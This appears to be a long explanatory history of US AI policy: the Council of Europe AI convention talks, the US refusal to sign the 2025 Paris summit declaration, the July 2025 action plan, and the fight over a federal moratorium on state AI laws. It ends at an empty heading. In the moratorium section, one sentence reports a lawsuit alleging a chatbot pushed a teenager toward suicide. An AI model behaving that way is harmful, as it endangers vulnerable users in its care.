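The Council of Europe started exploring an AI treaty in 2019 and set up a drafting committee in 2022. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the talks from seven interviews, mostly with people who took part. The United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the negotiations. The Commission stalled until it had a mandate from its member states in November 2022, and serious bargaining began in spring 2023.

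Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had successfully asked for drafting sessions to be limited to countries that might sign the treaty. Campaigners and companies could comment on drafts and attend the plenary meetings, but did not take part in the drafting. Officials told Hoxtell that closed sessions were quicker and more candid, and that leaks had been complicating the talks. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) gave a different reason, that governments did not want their positions known, especially since the Americans had been trying to narrow the treaty from the first day.

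The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. At a session in Strasbourg in mid-2023, it proposed letting each party "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond AI designed, developed or used by the government or on its behalf. A party that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding private companies. The design was unusual because treaties more often let countries opt out of a duty than opt in to one. It would have spared governments the embarrassment of openly exempting their companies from a human rights treaty. Britain, Canada and Israel backed the proposal, and Japan later joined them.

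The Commission wanted the reverse, with companies covered by default and governments free to exempt them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), the Europeans wanted the support of the country with the leading AI companies, but feared that letting it exempt those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty. The Council of Europe's staff had been tolerant of the American proposal because they wanted many signatories. An anonymous source told Euractiv that the staff may also have hoped for American money to promote the treaty, as the United States was already paying for similar work on the organisation's cybercrime convention.

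A session in January 2024 ended in stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and its four allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. Negotiators settled the matter in March. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), sent to its parliamentary assembly that month, contained a nearly final version of Article 3.

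Article 3 gives every party a duty concerning companies and requires it to explain how it will meet that duty. The European Commission read the article the same way when it proposed ratification in 2025. Under the 2023 proposal, a government that stayed silent would have had no such duty. The Americans avoided having to apply the convention's detailed rules to companies, but they did not get the full exemption they had asked for. Observers disagree about what this compromise was. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls the American-backed alternative an opt-out, but neither label fits the text well.

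A party can declare how it will apply the convention to private actors when it signs or wait until it ratifies. Norway signed on the same day as the United States and declared then that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The United States made no declaration when it signed, so the administration could sign without telling Congress or the companies how it planned to apply the convention to the private sector.

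### The national security exemption

Under Article 3, a party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law and with respect for democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the convention altogether. An intelligence agency's use of AI for surveillance could therefore be exempt from the convention's rules on remedies and risk assessment, but not from the country's other human rights obligations. Civil society groups warned that governments could use the exemption as cover for abuses.

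Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, partly because a country such as China would then be unable to join without accepting limits on its security services. They also thought that countries claiming to respect human rights should not make an exception for themselves. The European Commission had no mandate to agree. EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, the EU's own AI law, and wanted the convention to match. The Americans eventually accepted the EU's position.

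### Whose interests the American position served

If Hoxtell's account is right, the security agencies are the least likely source of the American position. By mid-2023 the draft already excluded national defence, so the American military had little at stake. The account rests mainly on two interviews from July 2025, one with a government participant and one with a campaigner, and it does not show how hard the Americans pressed.

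Companies clearly benefited, but there is little evidence that they drove the policy. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the firms that took part. Hoxtell found that company representatives mostly held back because they could see early on that the treaty would put no new direct duties on them, and their attendance fell sharply after a full draft appeared in July 2023. This is only weak evidence that they were indifferent, because companies have no need to lobby for something their government is already demanding, and any pressure they applied in Washington would not have been visible in Strasbourg.

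The best-documented explanation for the American position is legal. The Biden administration had no general power to regulate how private companies used AI, and Congress had not decided whether to provide one. The American position closely matched the limits of the administration's authority. The negotiators accepted binding rules for federal agencies and for private contractors working for government, where Congress had already given the executive branch authority. If the administration had wanted only to spare companies, it would have had reason to resist the rule on contractors too, although that rule was probably only a small burden on them.

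The Loop traces the American position to Biden's executive order on AI, but the Americans made their opt-in proposal about five months before Biden signed the order. The Loop also describes the order as covering only federal agencies, although its reporting duty applied to some private developers. More likely, the order and the negotiating position both resulted from the lack of legislation.

Fear of a hostile Senate is a plausible motive, but so far it is only inferred. Hoxtell's interviewees spoke of an undecided Congress and the limits of executive power, and he does not report anyone counting votes towards the required two-thirds. Parts of the convention would make the Senate's consent harder to win. Senators have usually attached reservations, which exclude or modify particular duties, when consenting to human rights treaties, but the convention forbids all reservations except one for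 federal countries. That exception would make consent easier, because it lets a federal government respect its constituent states' powers and only encourage them to act on matters within their control. It is not documented who asked for the exception.

The negotiators told the Europeans that Washington could sign only with an opt-in. As in the Panama talks, they had an incentive to overstate a constraint at home, which is a reason to treat their explanation with some caution. The record in Congress supports them, at least on the main point, since the Senate was still months from publishing even its roadmap when the talks deadlocked.

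### Where the convention stands in late 2026

Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, signed the convention for the United States in Vilnius. The US State Department (2024) presented it as a shared baseline for AI activities "by governments" and did not mention ratification or the Senate. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still listed the American signature, with no ratification or withdrawal (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

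Those records do not show whether Biden or Trump ever sent the convention to the Senate, because an international treaty register tracks only the steps that governments report abroad. The convention itself does not require a Senate vote and leaves each country to follow its own procedure. The closest precedent suggests submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, since the Senate consented to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2006. A president could instead try an executive agreement, arguing that existing law already allows the government to control its own agencies' use of AI. The convention's duty to address private-sector risks would make that argument harder, though each country's freedom to choose how to meet that duty would help.

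The Trump administration has left the signature in place, as far as the register shows. In 2019 Trump did disown a predecessor's signature, when his administration told the United Nations that the United States would not join the Arms Trade Treaty, which Obama's administration had signed. Leaving the AI convention alone is poor evidence of support, because a signature by itself obliges a country only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. When Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in January 2025, he also removed the domestic policy that had matched the convention's rules for public bodies. Hoxtell judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States would ratify under Trump.

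The register listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the European Union had ratified the convention. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on May 15, and the EU declared that it would cover private companies through the AI Act. The convention takes effect and becomes binding only after five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states.

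### The argument over the compromise

Critics say that the negotiators weakened the treaty for a country that might never join it. Before the signing, Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* argued that concessions on private companies had done little to make American ratification more likely, because it was hard to imagine the Senate consenting to any major new human rights treaty. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Campaigners thought the negotiators should not have compromised on companies, because they believed most of the risks to human rights come from AI that companies design and use.

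Defenders reply that a broad text lets more countries join. The European Commission said that international reach had been one of the EU's objectives, and Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain among the governments that preferred many signatories to a stricter text. They could accept this because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the convention required. The compromise left people in other countries worse off, since their governments could now choose a looser commitment. Ukraine, for instance, has declared that it will use "other appropriate measures".

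The results so far favour the critics. The five countries that had threatened not to sign, the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, all signed, Canada and Japan in February 2025. None of them had ratified by October 2026. But most of the Council of Europe's own members had not ratified either, and nobody had asked for the compromise on their behalf, so American politics cannot fully explain the delay. The cybercrime convention also took years to gain members outside Europe.

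A later American president could ratify the convention with a narrow declaration on private companies, then widen the declaration without renegotiating the text. Applying the convention's full rules to those companies would still require the legislation that Biden's negotiators lacked.

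## The refusal to sign the Paris declaration in 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris, on February 10 and 11, 2025, was the first meeting in the Bletchley series after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. About 60 countries signed its declaration, which was non-binding, like the texts that Biden's officials had accepted at Bletchley and Seoul. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, which had started the series. The administration gave no immediate explanation. The evidence for its motives comes from its first three weeks in office, from what people close to the talks told reporters, and from what it did later in 2025.

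### From the inauguration to the summit

On January 20, the day he took office, Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In the preamble, Trump condemned "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in federal institutions and blamed "climate extremism" for inflation, but he did not mention AI. The other revoked orders included ones on racial equity, environmental justice and climate-related financial risk. Until July, Trump left in force another Biden order on AI, signed on January 14, to speed up the building of data centres.

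Trump issued the replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on January 23. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. The new order has no provision on cooperation with other governments, although the summit was less than three weeks away.

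The choice of delegates showed a similar change of priorities. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported on February 7 that Vice President JD Vance would lead the delegation, with Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office. The administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including those from the US AI Safety Institute. The institute had tested models jointly with Britain and chaired the international network of similar institutes, so the administration excluded the people who had done most of the technical work of the earlier summits.

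By then the text of the declaration was nearly final. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated January 30 and reported that American officials looked unlikely to sign. On February 7 the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went out to EU member states for adoption, with "a minor update in the title". Worldcrunch pointed out that diplomats usually work on such a document for weeks and leave only a few disputed passages for leaders to settle. The Trump administration had been in office for ten days when the leaked draft was written, so it probably did little to shape the text.

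Vance spoke on February 11. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and be free of ideological bias, that the administration would oppose excessive regulation, and that workers would benefit.

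Vance spent much of the speech complaining about European governments. He objected to reports that some of them were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and he criticised the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online content. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, without naming China. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, noted that Vance spent no time on "guardrails" against the abuse of AI.

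Vance's speech had something for most of Trump's supporters. He offered the light-regulation camp fewer rules at home and pressure on Europe to loosen its own. For security hawks, he pledged to protect American chips and AI from theft. For the populist right, he attacked "massive" companies that ask for safety rules, saying he suspected they wanted protection from competitors. He gave safety advocates very little, though near the end he acknowledged that their concerns still had some place.

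Vance did not explain the refusal to sign the declaration. Confirmation that the United States and Britain would not sign came soon after he began speaking, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

### The declaration

The official copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The French presidency's press version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), has 73 entries because it also includes private organisations and bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD. It lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which may help explain why press counts differed slightly. Although the American government did not sign, a few American organisations did, including the Center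 for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. None of the largest American developers is on the list.

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had joined the Bletchley declaration and are also missing from the list of Paris signatories. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, counts several Bletchley participants as having refused to sign. A government could also be missing because it did not attend the summit or had not decided whether to sign.

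The signatories set six priorities: widening access to AI, making it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", encouraging innovation while "avoiding market concentration", improving AI's effects on work, making it environmentally sustainable, and strengthening international governance. The declaration covers only civilian uses, and its concrete measures were small. Nine governments, not including the United States, had founded a platform for "public interest" AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

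Several passages conflicted with positions that the administration had already taken or that Vance took that morning.

| Wording in the declaration | Position of the administration |
|---|---|
| "Inclusive" AI, with attention to "gender equality, linguistic diversity" | Trump had condemned diversity and inclusion programmes on January 20 |
| AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" | Trump had attacked "climate extremism" and started to leave the Paris climate agreement |
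| "Coordination in international governance", with a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI | Trump had made American "dominance" the goal of AI policy |
| Further work on AI's risks to "information integrity" | Vance criticised European rules on "so-called misinformation" |

Other passages were closer to the administration's views, since Vance also favoured open competition and good outcomes for workers. The United States refused to sign even though President Emmanuel Macron of France had already moved the summit away from safety and somewhat closer to the American position. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Macron wanted a mood of optimism and investment, and he announced more than €109 billion for AI in France.

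The declaration contains little about severe risk. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over advanced systems. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the Paris summit, but the declaration includes none.

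Safety advocates therefore disliked it as well. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged countries not to sign. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the leaked draft "actively worse than nothing". He quoted another commentator, Daniel Eth, who thought the United States should refuse to sign if the text really avoided dangerous weapons and loss of control in favour of "DEI stuff". The declaration had few defenders in Washington, since the people there who cared most about AI safety did not want this version.

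### Why the administration refused

There is some evidence that American officials tried to change the declaration's wording before rejecting it. The Times of London reported that they opposed the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal (republished by Storyfa as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*). An official from a signatory country who attended the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off (reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, cites another Times report that the United States had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

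These accounts are anonymous or second-hand, and they differ in emphasis. The last one can be checked against the published declaration, which contains nothing on existential risk but mentions the environment and the United Nations several times each. If that account is right, the Americans got one of their three demands, though perhaps not through their own efforts, since France had already been playing down existential risk. They would probably have signed some version of the text, although they may instead have asked for deletions they knew the hosts would refuse. The administration signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which also suggests that it did not object to summit declarations as such.

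Biden's officials had accepted similar phrases at Seoul, so the wording alone does not explain the refusal. The phrases became a problem when the president changed. Trump was openly hostile to them well before the negotiations over the Paris declaration. His party's 2024 platform had attacked the "Leftwing ideas" in Biden's order, and on his first day back in office he began to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Three weeks after condemning inclusion programmes and climate policy, he would have had trouble explaining to his supporters why his vice president had signed a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence". Outsiders cannot tell whether conviction or the fear of annoying supporters counted for more.

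Party conflict over Biden's AI policy is part of the background, but it explains the January revocation better than the February refusal. Trump cancelled the AI order together with dozens of unrelated Biden policies, which looks like partisanship. France and India, however, produced the Paris text. Its passage most closely tied to Biden's diplomacy was the praise for Bletchley and Seoul, and none of the press accounts lists this among the American objections. The administration also kept some of what it inherited, including the safety institute in altered form and, for a time, the data-centre order. The partisan argument of 2023 and 2024 probably mattered mostly because it had led Republicans to associate AI governance with Democratic views on equity and climate.

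The chronology suggests that China's signature was not why the United States refused to sign. Reports that the Americans were unlikely to sign appeared the week before the final session, and on the morning of that session the Bangkok Post's *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* cited media reports that neither Britain nor the United States would accept the text "as it stands". Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, led with the fact that France and India had secured Beijing's signature but not London's or Washington's. Vance also warned about authoritarian regimes and, according to the Times report, walked out of Macron's dinner on February 10 in protest at Chinese comments, though he thanked Macron for the "lovely dinner" the next morning. However, none of the accounts of the American objections mentions China's signature as a reason.

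Distrust of China may also have contributed to the refusal because of what the declaration said, regardless of who else had signed it. The signatories gave a large role to the United Nations, where American hawks think China has too much influence, and said they looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai.

The evidence that industry pressure led to the refusal is fairly weak. In March, Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift", and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* approved of it on the day he gave it. Both were praising Vance's general approach, and approval after a decision does not show that anyone had lobbied for it. Companies had little reason to spend effort on a declaration that gave them no duties when European laws were costing them money.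 They also disagreed with one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because he thought it had done too little to prepare for safety threats.

Industry did have influence through appointments. Krishnan, one of the two White House officials that Reuters named in the delegation, had recently been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Ben Horowitz's venture capital firm. David Sacks, also a venture capitalist, was the AI and crypto adviser and one of the three officials in charge of the new action plan. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company and was then a senior adviser to Trump, had attacked the "woke" side of AI safety. With these people in government, companies hardly needed to apply pressure from outside. But their presence explains the administration's general attitude to AI regulation better than it explains a dispute about inclusion and the United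 Nations, which had little commercial importance.

Trump's preferences and the declaration's wording therefore explain most of the refusal. Neither is a sufficient explanation alone, because a different president had signed similar language and Trump later signed a text that was worded differently.

### Britain as a comparison

Britain's Labour government also refused to sign, though it did not share Trump's disputes with Biden and had no general objection to sustainability or inclusion. It signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainable AI and cybersecurity the same day. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson agreed with much of the declaration but thought it provided too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address the harder national security questions that AI raises.

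British officials publicly complained that the declaration was too vague, but a person close to the government told the Financial Times that it was "too restrictive". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with.

Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. The government denied it and told reporters that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". Scholars quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* thought Britain was influenced both by alignment with Washington and by its older preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Britain had practical reasons to stay close to Trump. He had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain wanted investment from American AI companies. But it did not copy American policy. Peter Kyle,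 the technology secretary, promised that week to go ahead with mandatory safety testing that would cover American companies.

If the official explanation is true, Britain wanted the declaration to say more about security and governance, whereas the United States reportedly wanted whole subjects removed. Strengthening the text to win over Britain could therefore have made it less acceptable to the United States. The comparison also shows that a government could reject the declaration without sharing Trump's views on diversity or climate. The two decisions were probably not independent, so the comparison cannot show what Britain would have done if the United States had signed.

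### A decision that needed no vote

Like the earlier summit texts, the declaration needed no vote in Congress. The refusal is therefore good evidence of what the executive branch wanted, but almost no evidence of what Congress would have blocked.

Congress had not prevented Biden from signing at Bletchley and Seoul, even though Republicans held the House. By February 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, so Trump faced less opposition there than Biden had. The change of president was decisive. In Putnam's terms, Trump used his own veto as chief negotiator. The domestic win-set, meaning the range of agreements that could win enough support at home, remained untested for a president who wanted an agreement.

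Refusing also did little political damage at home. Light-regulation groups were pleased, and safety advocates were unlikely to campaign for a text that they had called worse than nothing. The damage was mostly to relations with France and other allies. If the declaration had included joint testing of frontier models, which had supporters in both parties and among the companies, a refusal might have met more resistance at home, though there is no way to tell from Paris how much more.

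### The renamed institute and the July action plan

Britain and the United States both soon dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and CSIS reported widespread rumours in Paris that the American one would follow. On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

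Lutnick kept the body inside NIST and left it with much of its earlier work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models. But it would concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign systems, and in September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its international role changed more. Under Biden it had brought other governments together to develop common tests, but Lutnick told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

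The institute survived, although Trump could have closed it with little difficulty. It still had supporters in industry and the Senate, and testing models for weapons risks appealed to security hawks. The administration was evidently willing to keep part of Biden's safety policy once it had removed the language and international aims it disliked.

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on July 23, 2025, under the title *Winning the Race*. One of its three parts, on diplomacy and security, proposes exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to allies and partners so that they do not come to depend on Chinese suppliers. It also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls and for pressure on allies to adopt matching ones.

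The plan criticises the organisations that the Paris signatories had praised. It lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies working on AI governance, and complains that too many such efforts have favoured burdensome rules, promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It instructs American diplomats to argue in these bodies for innovation and against Chinese influence, but does not tell them to leave. A separate section on domestic policy directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. All three subjects had appeared in the Paris declaration in some form.

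This fits the press accounts of the American objections in February and makes it more credible that the United States refused to sign because of the declaration's wording. It does not prove this, because officials wrote the plan five months later and may have worked out their reasons in the meantime.

The July plan was more specific about severe risk than the Paris declaration. It called for the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for national security dangers, and for screening of synthetic DNA orders to make biological weapons harder to build. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued after Paris that the United States would find it easier to cooperate on a narrow set of security risks than on a broad social agenda. The plan supports his view on the subjects that interested the administration, but it proposes no international agreement to test or limit frontier models.

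The Trump administration drew a similar distinction at the United Nations in September 2025. Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

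## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

The Trump administration argued against foreign rules for AI while also trying to stop American states from making their own. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1 on July 1, three weeks before the action plan came out. Later proposals offered more to defenders of state authority in return for preemption, but none had become law by early December 2026.

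Congress voted on the moratorium but never on the summit declarations, so the moratorium fight gives more direct evidence of what American legislators will accept on AI. The 99 to 1 count is easy to misread, however.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order. Biden's order required only reports, but SB 1047 would have made developers write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

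OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, although Congress was not close to passing any. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, so the dispute did not follow party lines.

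Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about the others. He thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their report in June 2025 favoured making developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener based his next bill on that report.

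### What the companies asked for in 2025

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its coming AI action plan. In its submission of March 13, OpenAI proposed giving developers relief from state AI bills in return for working voluntarily with a federal body. Google wanted federal law to replace differing state rules, especially on frontier models, and wanted American diplomats to oppose restrictive AI rules abroad. Both companies also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic, which did not ask for preemption, wanted the government to test models for national security risks and tighten export controls on chips.

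The companies justified these requests by citing a race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The companies argued that America's lead is valuable but small, and that state laws could erase that lead because complying with many sets of rules takes time and money. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman told Ted Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could follow 50 different sets of regulation.

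Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the argument on its own terms. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by sacrificing safety rules soon disappears. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation makes it easier for adversaries to obtain dangerous capabilities.

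His point about the gap can support either side, because a delay of months could erase a lead that lasts only months. Much depends on how much a given law would slow developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills with the EU's AI Act and the companies' voluntary frameworks, and found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A developer that already publishes a safety plan loses little speed when a state requires one. The companies had a better case against laws that might come later. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals, though many had nothing to do with frontier models.

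### The moratorium reaches the Senate

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Republicans used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps mainly non-budgetary provisions out of such bills. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* recounts that Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the rule by requiring states to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money.

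The first Senate text, released on June 5, applied to $500 million in new funding, according to Reason. Maria Cantwell, now the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later version put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. The funding condition satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian, but it gave rural states a new reason to object.

The moratorium's opponents came from across the political spectrum and had different reasons for opposing it. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, listed as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Cantwell wanted to protect state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some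 Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked the threat to broadband grants.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect children and musicians. Nashville's music industry had championed her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without permission. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She called the moratorium a licence to market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

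The populist right broke with the light-regulation camp over the moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against it, and Senator Josh Hawley promised to help remove it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill, then said she had not known it contained the moratorium. After the Senate vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now," according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Conservatives like Greene objected both to the loss of state power and to the companies that would benefit. In Paris, Vance had been able to please both populists and investors by attacking European rules and large companies in one speech, but the moratorium forced Republicans to choose between the two groups.

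Safety advocates also opposed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. But most of the recorded objections concerned children, artists, jobs, fraud and state authority. Fear of a catastrophe from frontier AI played a smaller part, so the vote is weak evidence of support for international limits on frontier models.

### How the last compromise collapsed

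Over the final weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version that reduced the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and on copying artists' voices. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that critics feared it would still stop states from enforcing any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Even a child-safety law that qualified for the exemption could fail that test.

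Blackburn backed out of the compromise on Monday evening. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision, and Cruz withdrew the compromise. He said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before and that "outside interests" had killed it. He blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors.

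The vote came after four in the morning on July 1, during an overnight session on the budget bill. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

### What the tally measured

Republicans held 53 seats, and the Democrats and their allies held 47. Since all 47 opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment to do so, and Hawley had already declared his opposition to the moratorium, so the amendment needed only one more Republican vote. Once the moratorium was certain to be removed, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by defending it, and doing so would have put them on record against their own governors and grieving parents. They also wanted to finish the budget bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50 with Vance's tie-breaking vote.

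Cruz's vote shows that the tally is a poor guide to individual senators' preferences, since nobody in the Senate had worked harder for the moratorium. Even Tillis's vote is ambiguous, because he opposed the whole budget bill. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

The senators also voted only on the ten-year version tied to broadband money, never on the five-year compromise. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. That is possible, though he had an interest in saying so.

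Several opponents were willing to accept preemption in exchange for federal rules. Blackburn said in her statement that Congress could not block state laws "until" it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell also wanted a new federal framework. The vote therefore shows that a Senate majority would not accept preemption with nothing in return, but not how many senators would oppose preemption combined with duties for developers. Congress spent much of 2026 looking for a bargain of that kind. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said right after the defeat that he would keep trying.

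### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York used the opening to enact their own laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), a centrist policy group, the law mainly requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents, and respect protections for employees who raise concerns. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Wiener had dropped the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. Under SB 53, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but must publish its approach and follow it.

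Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had presented rules as a danger in the race with China when it lobbied in Washington, but it was willing to use a European code to avoid a separate Californian one. These positions are consistent if its main aim was to have a single set of rules.

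New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill, like SB 1047, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban and in December signed a version much closer to SB 53. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and takes effect in January 2027. An AI-industry super PAC later spent heavily against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress. Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in May 2026.

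### The executive order of December 2025

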